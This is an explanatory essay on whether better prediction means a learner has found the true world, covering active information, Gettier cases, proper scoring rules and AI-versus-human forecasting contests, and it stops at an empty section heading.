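# Does Better Prediction Mean a Learner Has Found the True World?

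## What it means to learn a proposition and to know the world behind it

Predictive accuracy is how closely a learner's forecasts match outcomes it has not yet seen, on average over some range of cases. The learner may be a person or a computer program. Statisticians, philosophers of science and builders of machine-learning systems (programs that find patterns in data) rely on predictive accuracy because it is often the one thing about a learner that an outsider can measure. It is less clear what the measurement shows, because a learner can give the right answer for a reason that has little to do with the facts that make it right.

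Hössjer, Díaz-Pachón and Rao (2022) describe such a case in *A Formal Framework for Knowledge Acquisition*. The leaders of a weekend youth camp must decide five days ahead whether to pack for outdoor activities, which are possible only if the temperature stays within a certain range on both days. They consult a weather forecast and then a prophet. In one variant, both sources are biased but still get the yes-or-no question right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the activities need between 10 and 25 degrees, and the forecaster expects 23 on both days, but the temperature turns out to be 12. The leaders are still right to pack for outdoor activities, but someone who used the same forecast to choose a sleeping bag would be cold at night.

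A long record of right answers is some evidence that a learner has found what produces them, though a single weekend's forecast shows little. A forecaster who was eleven degrees out every week would sooner or later get the yes-or-no question wrong as well. The strength of the evidence also depends on which cases the record covers. A forecaster who is right on 90 of 100 summer weekends has an accuracy of 90 per cent for summer weekends, but that record supports no conclusion about January. Hössjer and colleagues observe that people in machine learning usually judge an algorithm by how well it predicts the outcome, and pay less attention to how close its picture of the case comes to the real one. In their terms, the field aims at learning and neglects knowledge acquisition.

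### Worlds, truth sets and beliefs

A statistical model is a family of candidate descriptions of how some data arise, and a parameter is the number, or list of numbers, that picks out one of them. For a coin, the parameter is the probability of heads, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Hössjer and colleagues treat each value as a possible world, meaning a candidate for how things are that is complete at least as far as the model goes. The true world is the value that holds, say 0.52, which the person tossing the coin does not know.

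A proposition's truth set is the collection of these worlds in which it is true. The truth set of "the coin is fair to within five percentage points" is every value from 0.45 to 0.55. Since 0.52 lies in that range, the proposition is true. Most truth sets contain many worlds, so a person can be right that the true world is in the set but wrong about which world it is, as in the camp forecast.

Beliefs enter as probabilities over worlds. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities she holds before seeing the data, and her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. In an example that Hössjer and colleagues return to several times, a teacher sets a take-home test to find out whether a child has learned addition. Each question offers one right and one wrong answer. The teacher considers three worlds: the child guesses, the child can add, or the child cannot add but gets help. The proposition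 is that the child is expected to score well, and its truth set contains the world with the able child and the world with the helped one. The teacher's prior gives each world one third. A guesser gets each question right with probability 0.5, and a child who can add or has help gets it right with probability 0.8. Once the teacher has marked ten answers, she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(x \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid x)\,P_0(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(D \mid x')\,P_0(x')}$$

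Here $x$ is a world, $D$ is the data, $P_0(x)$ is the world's prior probability, and $P(D \mid x)$ is the probability of seeing those data if $x$ is the true world. The sum runs over all worlds and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. A world's probability rises if it made the data more probable than the worlds did on average, and falls if it made them less probable.

Suppose the child gets eight answers right. The posterior is then about 7 per cent for guessing and 47 per cent for each of the other two worlds, ability and help, so the teacher's belief in the proposition has risen from 67 per cent to 93. If the child can in fact add, the teacher is right, and more confident than before. Her belief that the child can add has also risen, from 33 per cent to 47, but it cannot pass 50 per cent however long she makes the test, because each possible score is as likely with help as with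 ability.

She needs a different kind of evidence. If a reliable observer reports that the child worked alone, she can rule out the world with the helper, and her belief that the child can add rises to about 87 per cent. Her belief that the child is expected to score well falls from 93 per cent to 87, because she has ruled out one of the two worlds in which it would be true. She is now less confident in a true statement, even though her picture of the child has improved.

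Hössjer and colleagues say that a person has learned a proposition if it is true and she believes it more strongly than an ignorant baseline does, or if it is false and she believes it less strongly. The baseline is usually someone who spreads belief evenly over all the possible worlds, and a logarithmic measure called active information quantifies the difference. Knowledge acquisition also requires her belief to concentrate around the true world. Data do not guarantee either learning or knowledge acquisition. For example, Tsar Nicholas II thought the Japanese were weak and listened to advisers whose reports were slanted the same way. He entered the Russo-Japanese War practically certain that Russia would win, but it lost.

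When the data are sound and the model makes different predictions for different worlds, more data do help. In the best case the method is what statisticians call consistent, meaning that its estimate, or its posterior, converges to the true world as the data grow without limit. In the coin example, someone who starts with belief spread evenly over chances of heads from 0 to 1 gives the fairness proposition a probability of 10 per cent. Five heads in ten tosses raise that to about 27 per cent, and 520 heads in a thousand raise it to about 97. The probability fluctuates along the way, but in the long run the posterior concentrates on the coin's actual chance of heads, so the tosser learns the truth about both the proposition and the coin. The teacher who marks unsupervised tests can't expect the same convergence from marking more of them.

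### Justified true belief

Philosophers drew the same distinction earlier, when they asked what knowledge requires beyond true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does, but William did not know that it would. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Theaetetus*, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a jury that a lawyer has talked into a true belief by sophistry. The standard remedy is to require that the belief also be justified, so that knowledge is justified true belief. Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) start from this definition in *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge*. In their terms, an agent that believes a true proposition has learned it, but knows it only if the belief is also justified.

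Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, uses two similar cases to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is aware of neither fact. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own and he has never counted them.

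According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all epistemologists now accept that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, and such cases date back at least to the Indian philosopher Dharmottara in the eighth century. Surprisingly, Hössjer and colleagues write that justified true belief is generally agreed to be at least a sufficient condition for knowledge, and the references they cite for this include Gettier's paper, which argues the opposite.

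The slip is less serious than it may seem, because Hössjer and colleagues go on to define a stricter condition than Gettier's justification. They count a belief as justified only if it has moved towards the true world, whereas Gettier allows that a person may be justified in believing something false, as Smith is. In their terms, Smith puts nearly all his probability on worlds in which Jones gets the job. He gives the true world, in which he gets it himself, less probability than he would have if the president had told him nothing. He has therefore learned the proposition about the coins without acquiring knowledge, and Gettier also concludes that Smith lacks knowledge.

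Smith reasoned well from the evidence he had, and he could not have found the fault by inspecting his own reasoning. Internalists, who think that justification depends wholly on states inside the person, could therefore fairly complain that the statistical definition describes something other than justification. Externalists, who let facts outside the person count, have less to object to.

### Bayesian belief and a frequentist truth

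The definition also requires that one world be actual whatever the learner believes, and the mathematics of belief does not supply this. Statisticians have long disagreed about what a probability is. For a frequentist, it is the rate at which something happens over many repetitions. A parameter then has one fixed, unknown value, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability that this value is 0.52. A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, and so can spread it over the values of a parameter and revise it as data come in. The papers of 2022 and 2025 combine the two views. The teacher's 93 per cent is a Bayesian degree of belief, while the assumption that exactly one of her three worlds is actual, whatever she thinks, is frequentist. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues say that frequentism accounts for what is the case and Bayesianism for what an agent believes about it.

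The frequentist part is necessary because a purely Bayesian calculation has no term for which world is actual. Suppose two teachers start with the same prior, and each sees a pupil score eight out of ten. One pupil can add, while the other guessed and was lucky, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. Both teachers now believe with 93 per cent confidence that their pupil can be expected to score well. Every quantity that Bayes' rule yields is the same for both, even though the first teacher has learned something true and the second has become more confident of something false.

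Such a calculation can show how sure a teacher is and how much she should expect another ten questions to change her mind, but that expectation is an average over her own beliefs. Finding out how often a teacher in her position would be wrong requires holding the true world fixed and considering all the scores it might have produced.

Few working Bayesians hold this view in its pure form. The theory of how posteriors behave as data accumulate already assumes that one parameter value is true, as both papers acknowledge, and Díaz-Pachón and colleagues point out that Bayesians also test how well their models fit the data. A Bayesian can also accept that the child either can add or cannot. This leaves only the narrow claim that a posterior by itself cannot show whether the learner has come closer to the truth.

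The owner also cannot apply the definition alone. To say whether the teacher has acquired knowledge, one must know which world is the true one, and Hössjer and colleagues introduce a supervisor who knows whether the child can add and whether anyone helped. Examinations and computer simulations have such a person, but open scientific questions do not, so people must rely on indirect signs, the most obvious of which is successful prediction.

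Philosophers of science were arguing about whether predictive success is a sign of truth well before anyone trained a neural network. Scientific realists hold that a theory's predictive success is evidence that it is at least roughly true, since the success would otherwise be hard to explain. Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool for forecasting observations and see no need to believe in the things it describes. They can point to Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, which gave useful predictions of the planets' positions for centuries.

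*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) applies an example from Leibniz to neural networks. The ancient peoples of the Mediterranean always saw day turn to night and night to day within twenty-four hours. The rule they drew from this fails in Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, where the winter night lasts for weeks. More observations from Greece and Rome would never have exposed the error. An astronomer who knows that the earth spins on a tilted axis can derive the rule and also work out where it fails. A realist will say that the astronomer has found what produces day and night, while an instrumentalist can answer that the astronomer simply has a better instrument, one that predicts well in more places.

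## Scoring how much a learner has learned about a proposition

A realist and an instrumentalist can agree on how to measure what someone has learned about a single statement. To do so, Hössjer and colleagues list the possible worlds, fix a proposition and its truth set, and choose an ignorant baseline. Active information is then the logarithm of a ratio:

$$I^+(T) = \log_2 \frac{P(T)}{P_0(T)}$$

Here $T$ is the truth set, $P(T)$ is the probability the learner gives it, and $P_0(T)$ is the baseline, the probability the ignorant person gives it. The score is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A score of one bit means the learner gives the proposition twice the baseline probability, two bits means four times, and minus one bit means half.

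Díaz-Pachón and colleagues' test for learning, which they call condition K1, requires active information to be positive for a true proposition and negative for a false one. Knowledge acquisition adds conditions K2 and K3, which concern belief near the true world. Learning is full when the learner gives a true proposition a probability of 1 or a false one a probability of 0. For a true proposition, active information then reaches its maximum, $-\log_2 P_0(T)$. For a false one, it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

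For the proposition that a coin is fair to within 0.05, the baseline is 0.1, so the maximum is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. After $m$ heads in $k$ tosses, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T) = (k+1)\binom{k}{m}\int_{0.45}^{0.55} x^m (1-x)^{k-m}\,dx$$

| Tosses | Belief that the coin is nearly fair | Active information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 heads in 2 | 0.075 | −0.41 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.266 | 1.41 |
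| 520 heads in 1,000 | 0.97 | 3.28 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.998 | 3.320 |
| Full learning | 1 | 3.322 |

After ten evenly split tosses, the learner is 43 per cent of the way to the maximum score, and after a thousand she is within about two thousandths of a bit of it. She never reaches it, because the posterior always leaves some probability outside the truth set.

This number also measures how strongly the data favour the proposition. The chance of exactly five heads in ten tosses is 9.1 per cent when averaged over all possible coins, and 24.2 per cent when averaged over only the nearly fair ones. The second figure is 2.66 times the first, and the base-2 logarithm of 2.66 is again 1.41 bits.

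Active information measures how far a belief has moved, not how sure the learner is. The teacher in the take-home test was at first two-thirds sure that the child would be expected to score well, so she could gain at most 0.58 bits. She gained 0.48 bits when her belief rose to 93 per cent. The coin tosser is only 27 per cent sure of her proposition but has gained almost three times as many bits.

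Active information can also be positive for a false proposition. Suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.7 and it lands heads seven times in ten, the most likely result for such a coin. The tosser's belief that the coin is nearly fair rises from 10 per cent to 13, because the tosses have ruled out many coins even more lopsided than this one. The proposition is false, so her belief has moved the wrong way. Seventy heads in a hundred tosses would correct this, lowering her belief to about 0.1 per cent and the active information to below minus six bits.

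### Learning as a test with two kinds of error

K1 is easy to satisfy, since a rise in belief from 10 per cent to 11 can be enough. Hössjer and colleagues also treat learning as a hypothesis test, in which the tester decides in advance how much active information counts as significant. The null hypothesis is that the proposition is true, and she rejects it if the active information is no higher than her threshold. She makes a type I error if she rejects a true proposition and a type II error if she keeps a false one.

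Suppose she sets the threshold at a belief of one half, which for the coin is 2.32 bits. With ten tosses she always rejects the proposition, because even five heads and five tails leave her belief at 27 per cent. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.52, the proposition is true, so her type I error rate is 100 per cent. With a thousand tosses she rejects only if heads come up more than 550 times or fewer than 450, and the error rate drops to about 3 per cent. The proposition is false if the chance is 0.6 or 0.56, and she wrongly keeps it less than once in a thousand trials in the first case and about 27 per cent of the time in the second.

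Each of these rates depends on which world is true. The tester can work out the rate for every possible coin before she tosses anything, but she doesn't know which coin she has. A Bayesian could arrive at the same threshold by weighing the loss from rejecting a true proposition against the loss from keeping a false one. If the losses are equal, the best policy is to reject whenever belief falls below one half. The Bayesian chooses this rule to keep her expected loss low, while the frequentist judges the same rule by how often it fails in a given world.

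### Learning at every step and learning by the end

Hössjer and colleagues define a strong and a weak sense of learning for a learner whose data arrive in stages. Strong learning requires that the active information for a true proposition never fall from one stage to the next, and that it rise at least once. Weak learning requires only that the active information be positive after the last stage.

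Coin tosses almost never meet the strong standard. Belief that the coin is nearly fair stays at exactly 10 per cent after the first toss, whichever way it lands. It drops to 7.5 per cent if the second toss matches the first and rises to 15 per cent if it differs. Over a longer run, belief never falls only if each successive pair of tosses contains one head and one tail. With a fair coin, the chance of that is one in 32 for ten tosses and one in $2^{500}$ for a thousand.

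The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly to what she saw, so these setbacks aren't mistakes. Her belief, averaged over the results a fair coin would produce, rises from 10 per cent to 11.2 per cent after two tosses and 12.5 per cent after three. Hössjer and colleagues have a separate definition for this case, in which learning is *expected* to occur.

The strong standard suits evidence that comes in a few large pieces. In one of their examples, a man wants to know whether an ancestor died during a famine. Radiometric dating of the remains narrows the death to a period mostly within the famine years, and then a reliable book gives the exact date. Each piece raises his belief in a true proposition. The standard can be too strict even for this kind of evidence, since the teacher fails it because of the accurate report that the child worked alone.

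### What the usual scores measure

Most people who test forecasters or machine-learning systems use other scores. One is accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of cases in which the learner's favoured answer was right. A learner who calls heads on every toss of a coin with a 0.52 chance of heads will be right 52 per cent of the time, whether she believes the chance is 0.51 or 0.99.

Scores for probabilities are more sensitive. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines two common ones for events that either happen or don't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For both, lower is better. Both are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

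An obvious alternative, a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the actual outcome, can reward her for misreporting her beliefs. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the example of a fair die. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a six is 17 per cent would score 0.72 on average if she reported 17 per cent, and 0.80 if she reported 5 per cent. Under a logarithmic score, she would do better on average with the honest forecast.

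Metaculus also uses a version of active information, which it calls the Baseline score. The score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability, and the proposition is the outcome that occurred. On a yes-or-no question the baseline is one half, so a forecast of 80 per cent earns $100\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or about 68 points, if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it scores $100\log_2(0.2/0.5)$, a loss of about 132 points. Each point is a hundredth of a bit.

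Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, she could be well calibrated by forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, even if she couldn't tell wet days from dry ones in advance. Discrimination measures that ability by checking whether she gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't.

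All of these scores compare a forecast with an outcome. Suppose one teacher is certain that the child can add, and another is certain that the child can't add but has a helper at home. Both give each answer on a home test an 80 per cent chance of being right. They will have the same accuracy, Brier score, log loss, calibration and discrimination on any number of home tests, although one of them is wrong about whether the child can add.

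A score does sometimes depend on how close the learner is to the true world. *Scoring Rules* notes that a forecaster gets the best expected log score by matching the distribution that generates the data. For a coin, that distribution is its chance of heads, so if the true chance is 0.52, someone who believes 0.52 has a better expected score than someone who believes 0.6. This works because each possible chance of heads implies a different forecast, whereas two of the teacher's three worlds imply the same one. Even for the coin, a forecaster who says 0.5 when the truth is 0.52 loses only about a thousandth of a bit per toss on average, which is hard to distinguish from luck without many tosses.

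The learner can't avoid the problem by computing active information for a truth set that contains only the true world, because she would need to know which world that is. She can instead average active information over the worlds in proportion to her own beliefs, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her posterior from the baseline. This measures how much her beliefs have changed, whether or not they have moved towards the truth.

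### Bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval to compare how well AI systems and people forecast real events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, using scores for accuracy, calibration and discrimination. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

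If these margins use the same formula as Metaculus's other head-to-head scores, the professionals in 2025 gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average. By the summer of 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one per cent. The bots have clearly become much better at forecasting, but only the two teams tied. On the individual leaderboard, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

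The answers don't exist when the forecasters submit their predictions, so no bot can have memorised them. This makes the result stronger evidence of forecasting ability than a high mark on an old exam would be, but it still measures only how well they predict outcomes. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a typical question that spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. One forecaster might extend the trend of earlier quarters, and another might estimate demand in each country and the output of each factory. If they arrive at the same probabilities, they get the same score. To find out which of them understands the car market, someone would have to ask a question on which their methods give different answers, such as what would happen if a factory closed.

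### Choosing the ignorant baseline

How much a forecaster appears to have learned also depends on the baseline. Another spring question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A forecast of 5 per cent looks well informed compared with a baseline of 50 per cent, but anyone who knows how rarely a company files in any period of a few weeks would start much lower.

The choice of baseline affects how to interpret ForecastBench, a second contest between AI systems and people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares the systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The forum post *The copier line* instead uses the market price that forecasters were shown. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Someone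 who copied the price would count as having learned a good deal if the baseline were a coin-flipper, but nothing if it were the market. Metaculus hides its community forecast at the start of many tournament questions because copying it would earn a decent score.

A more basic problem with the uniform baseline, long known to philosophers of probability, is that an even spread over the worlds depends on how one describes them. For example, one could describe a coin by the side it favours and the chance that two tosses differ. That chance runs from 0, for a coin that always lands the same way, to 0.5, for a fair one. The nearly fair coins are those for which it is at least 0.495. If the ignorant person spreads belief evenly over this scale, and evenly between the two sides, the baseline for near-fairness is 1 per cent instead of 10.

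After 500 heads in a thousand tosses, the two starting points lead to almost the same belief, 99.8 per cent and 99.3 per cent. But the active information is 3.32 bits on the first description and 6.63 bits on the second. More tosses will bring the beliefs closer together but not the active information scores, because each score always divides by its original baseline.

In this example the result of K1 is the same either way, because belief has risen from both baselines. With other propositions, a new description can reverse the sign if the truth set contains both worlds that fit the data well and worlds that fit them badly. So a number of bits means little unless its author also states the baseline and the reason for it. Hössjer and colleagues allow the ignorant person some background knowledge where it exists. When they consider whether a man called Adam will develop symptoms of a mental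 disorder within five years, their baseline is the share of the whole population that does.

Comparing two learners is less difficult because it doesn't require agreement on what perfect ignorance would look like, though the learners' own priors still matter. If both have the same baseline, subtracting one learner's active information from the other's cancels the baseline and leaves the logarithm of the ratio of their beliefs. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues use this difference to measure how biased one learner is relative to another. Metaculus's Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the rest, cancels the baseline in the same way.

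### The measure's disputed origin

Some readers will distrust active information because of its origins. William Dembski and Robert Marks introduced it in 2009 to measure how much a programmer's knowledge improves a computer search over a blind one. Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, and he and Marks used the measure to argue that evolution, viewed as a search, could succeed only if something had supplied it with information beforehand. Biologists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design. Critics of the search argument commonly reply that a blind search through every possible sequence is the wrong comparison, because natural selection works on small variations among organisms that already survive.

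The connection continues. Díaz-Pachón has written a paper with Marks that extends the measure, and Hössjer and colleagues suggest applying their framework to the "fine-tuning" of biological systems. Other researchers can reject those applications and still use the ratio. It follows from Bayes' rule, Metaculus uses it to rank forecasters, and its average over worlds and data is mutual information, a standard quantity in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The dispute is over whether a large number of bits implies a source that must have put them there. In the coin example, the 1.41 bits come from ten tosses, which we can say without a theory of evolution.

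However, the scoring of beliefs and the argument about evolution share a weakness, because both usually start from a uniform baseline. Anyone can make a success score a great many bits by dividing the possibilities finely enough, since this makes the success's baseline probability very small.

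## Checking whether a true belief rests on the true world

Active information rises whenever a learner moves belief into the truth set of a true proposition, even if the belief goes to the wrong worlds within that set. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues therefore add two conditions to K1, so that a learner who is right by luck, with a wrong picture of the world, does not count as knowing the proposition.

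Both conditions concern the belief she places near the true world, $x_0$, and so they need a distance between worlds. The ball $B_\varepsilon$ contains every world no further than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. K2 requires the learner to give some probability to every such ball, however small. K3 compares her with the ignorant baseline:

$$P(B_\varepsilon) \ge P_0(B_\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

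Her probability must be strictly greater for at least one radius. A learner who meets K1, K2 and K3 has acquired knowledge of the proposition. Full knowledge is a much stricter condition, because it requires all her belief to lie on the true world itself.

Suppose the possible worlds are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the ignorant person spreads belief evenly over them. A proposition is true in the worlds from 0.4 to 0.6, and the true world is 0.45. A learner is certain that the number lies between 0.5 and 0.6. She has fully learned the proposition and has the maximum active information, 2.32 bits. But she gives no probability to the numbers within 0.05 of the truth, where the ignorant person puts 10 per cent, so she fails both K2 and K3. A learner certain that the number lies between 0.4 and 0.5 would have the same active information and pass both.

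K3 has to cover every radius because a check at a large radius alone can miss the error. The first learner puts 50 per cent of her belief within 0.1 of the truth, while the ignorant person puts only 20 per cent there. She does worse than he does only at radii below 0.0625.

K2 is usually redundant, since it follows from K3 if the baseline gives some probability to the true world's neighbourhood. It matters when the learner and the ignorant person have both overlooked the truth. Suppose the true number is 0.75 but both consider only numbers up to 0.5. A learner who favours the upper end of that range is closer to the truth than the ignorant person and so satisfies K3, but fails K2 because the range includes no number near 0.75.

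A learner can also move closer to the true world while becoming less confident in a true proposition. In an example that a reviewer suggested to Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, the truth set is again 0.4 to 0.6, the true world is 0.6, and the learner becomes certain that the number lies between 0.59 and 0.79. She now assigns more belief than the baseline does to every small interval centred on 0.6. But her belief in the proposition has dropped from 20 per cent to 5, so she satisfies K2 and K3 but not K1.

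The example depends on the true number, 0.6, lying at the edge of the truth set. Even if a belief centred on 0.6 is very narrow, half of it falls outside the set. If the true number were 0.5, a learner who kept narrowing her belief around it would eventually have the whole belief inside the set.

### The teacher's three worlds

The teacher from the take-home test faces a similar trade. If the pupil guesses, the probability of eight right answers in ten is $45 \times 0.5^{10}$, or 4.4 per cent. If the pupil either can add or gets help, it is $45 \times 0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, or 30.2 per cent. The teacher started with equal belief in each of the three worlds, so her new beliefs are proportional to these probabilities.

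| Teacher's belief (per cent) | Guesses | Can add | Gets help | Expected to score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 33 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| After 8 right answers in 10 | 7 | 47 | 47 | 93 |
| After a reliable report of no help | 13 | 87 | 0 | 87 |

The report multiplies her belief in each of the two remaining worlds by 1.87. Her belief in the proposition still falls, because this gain is smaller than the loss from the helped pupil.

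Here, Hössjer and colleagues set the distance between two worlds to 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. With this distance, K3 requires only that belief in the true world has risen above one third. If the pupil can add, the teacher passes K1, K2 and K3 after the home test alone, although she still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the pupil can't add. She would also pass with the same beliefs if the pupil had got help.

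This is an odd thing to call knowledge. Hössjer and colleagues themselves write that the home test doesn't tell her whether the pupil can add, and that she can never reach full knowledge from such tests. Their condition for acquiring knowledge is better understood as a measure of progress from ignorance. A small step is enough to meet it, whereas philosophers who say that someone knows something usually mean more than that she has moved closer to knowing it.

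Knowledge acquisition, like learning, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires that the learner meet the standard for strong learning and that her belief in any ball around the true world never fall from one stage to the next. The teacher passes only the weak version, because the report already made her fail strong learning. If the proposition is instead that the pupil can add, the teacher's belief in it rises at both stages, and she passes the strong version too.

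### When the proposition names the true world

The second proposition is easier because its truth set contains only the true world. The degree of belief in the proposition therefore equals the degree of belief in the true world, so, as Hössjer and colleagues put it, nobody can learn such a proposition for the wrong reason.

Most propositions are true in more than one possible world. If a student may or may not have mastered each of ten skills, there are 1,024 possible worlds. She has mastered all ten skills in only one of them, but she has mastered fractions, one of the ten, in 512. A tutor who correctly believes that she has mastered fractions may still be wrong about the other nine skills.

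Hössjer and colleagues give choosing a strategy in a game as another case without a gap. In each possible world, one strategy is best, and the proposition is that the player has identified the right one. They conclude that it makes no sense to go beyond learning in game theory.

That conclusion depends on describing the world only by which strategy is best. Suppose a gambler is certain that the third of three fruit machines is the best because she thinks it returns £1.20 on average for each pound staked. It returns 95p, and the other two return less. She has full knowledge if a world specifies only which machine is best, but she is wrong about the true world if it specifies what each machine returns. Although she has chosen the best machine, she loses an average of 5p for each pound she stakes and would do better not to play.

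### Lucky data and stopped clocks

K1, K2 and K3 depend on what the learner believes, not on how she came to believe it. Suppose a second teacher loses the test papers and rolls a ten-sided die to get a mark. The die lands on eight, and she applies Bayes' rule as if she had marked eight right answers. Her pupil happens to be able to add. The second teacher's beliefs now match those of the teacher who marked the papers, so she meets the same conditions.

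Hössjer and colleagues give a second definition that can show when a learner's true belief doesn't rest on the true world. A learner is *expected* to acquire knowledge if her beliefs, averaged over all the data the true world might produce, meet the conditions. The teacher who marks the papers of a pupil who can add has an average belief of 85 per cent that the pupil is expected to score well and 43 per cent that the pupil can add, both above the baseline. For the teacher with the die, the averages over its ten faces are 44 per cent and 22 per cent, both below the baseline.

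To get this result, a critic has to use the die's real probabilities. Hössjer and colleagues' formula instead calculates the average using the learner's own account of how her data arise, and this teacher's account is wrong.

Reliabilists, who judge a belief by the process behind it, would agree that rolling a die can't justify a belief about whether children can add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. He left the required share vague, but it must be well above half.

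Averaging over data does not remove every kind of luck. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Suppose the clock stopped at three and it is now three o'clock. The man's belief concentrates around the true time, so he passes K1, K2 and K3 for the proposition that it is between two and four. He also passes the averaged version, because at three o'clock this clock shows three however often he looks.

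Two well-known conditions on knowledge do rule out the man's belief that it was between two and four. Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition requires that the person would not have believed the proposition if it had been false. The safety condition, which Ernest Sosa and others defend, requires that the proposition would be true if the person were to believe it. The man's belief fails both because he would still have held it had he come by at half past four. Both conditions consider what he would believe in other circumstances, whereas the averaged definition keeps the true world fixed and varies only the data.

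A defender of the formal definition can reply that a complete world should include the state of the clock. The true world is then "three o'clock, with the clock stopped", while the man puts nearly all his belief on "three o'clock, with the clock running". An ignorant person who gives a stopped clock an even chance puts more belief on the true world than the man does. As long as the distance between the two states of the clock is large, the man fails K3, much as Gettier's Smith does. The reply works only because someone thought to include the stopped clock among the possible worlds, so the definition can exclude only the kinds of luck that its user has foreseen.

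Reliabilists have a related difficulty, called the generality problem. A single act of forming a belief belongs to many types of process, and these can differ in reliability. Looking at clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, but looking at this stopped clock is not. Some reliabilists distinguish global reliability, over all uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations like the one at hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge uses both. The averaged definition has the same ambiguity. If the critic also treats the hour at which the clock stopped as random, the man's average belief falls back to the baseline and he no longer passes.

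### Reliability without reasons

Other philosophers think that even perfect reliability is not enough to justify a belief. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power never fails but who has no reason to think that he has it. When this power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York, BonJour says, the belief is unjustified.

The youth camp's prophet raises the same problem. Hössjer and colleagues say that if the prophet always speaks the truth and the leaders rely on him, the leaders have full knowledge of the weekend's temperatures. They don't require the leaders to have any reason to trust him. BonJour would presumably object. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) also gives grounds for objecting, since it argues that being right with probability one is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. An externalist can accept that the leaders know the temperatures,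 though many people would hesitate to say so.

Crispin Sartwell takes the opposite view, that true belief is already knowledge. According to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), he excludes lucky guesses by denying that a guess is a belief, since a belief must fit into a coherent system of other beliefs. The learner who is certain of 0.5 to 0.6 has a coherent system, so on Sartwell's view she knows that the number lies between 0.4 and 0.6. He could still agree that she is worse placed than someone certain of 0.4 to 0.5, because she will give the wrong answer if asked whether the number is below 0.5.

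In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) treat what a person knows as relative to a question. They rank the possibilities her evidence leaves open by how probable the corresponding answer to the question is. She believes that the truth is among the most probable answers, including just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a set threshold. What she knows also depends on what is true, because she can't know that a possibility is false if its answer is at least as probable as the true one.

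One of their examples is a scale that measures how much heavier an apple is than an orange. Suppose it reads 20 grams, with a standard deviation of 2 grams. With a threshold of about 95 per cent, someone using the scale believes that the difference is between 16 and 24 grams. If the reading is exactly right, she also knows that the difference is in this range. If the real difference is 26 grams, she knows only that it is between 14 and 26.

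A stricter version, following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, adds a margin for error. If the real difference is 23 grams, her belief that it is between 16 and 24 is true, but she knows only that it is between about 14.5 and 25.5. On either version, she knows less as the instrument's error grows, whereas K3 counts any improvement on ignorance.

Goodman and Salow's account gives two verdicts on the learner who is certain that the number is between 0.5 and 0.6 when it is 0.45. If the question is what the number is, no answer is less probable than the true one, so she can rule out nothing that her evidence leaves open and doesn't know that the number is between 0.4 and 0.6. She does know this if the question is only whether the number lies in that range. Goodman and Salow recognise that yes-or-no questions make knowledge this easy to attain and leave their account open to Gettier's objection.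 They suggest that one might respond by denying that any context raises such a question.

### How the choice of distance changes the verdict

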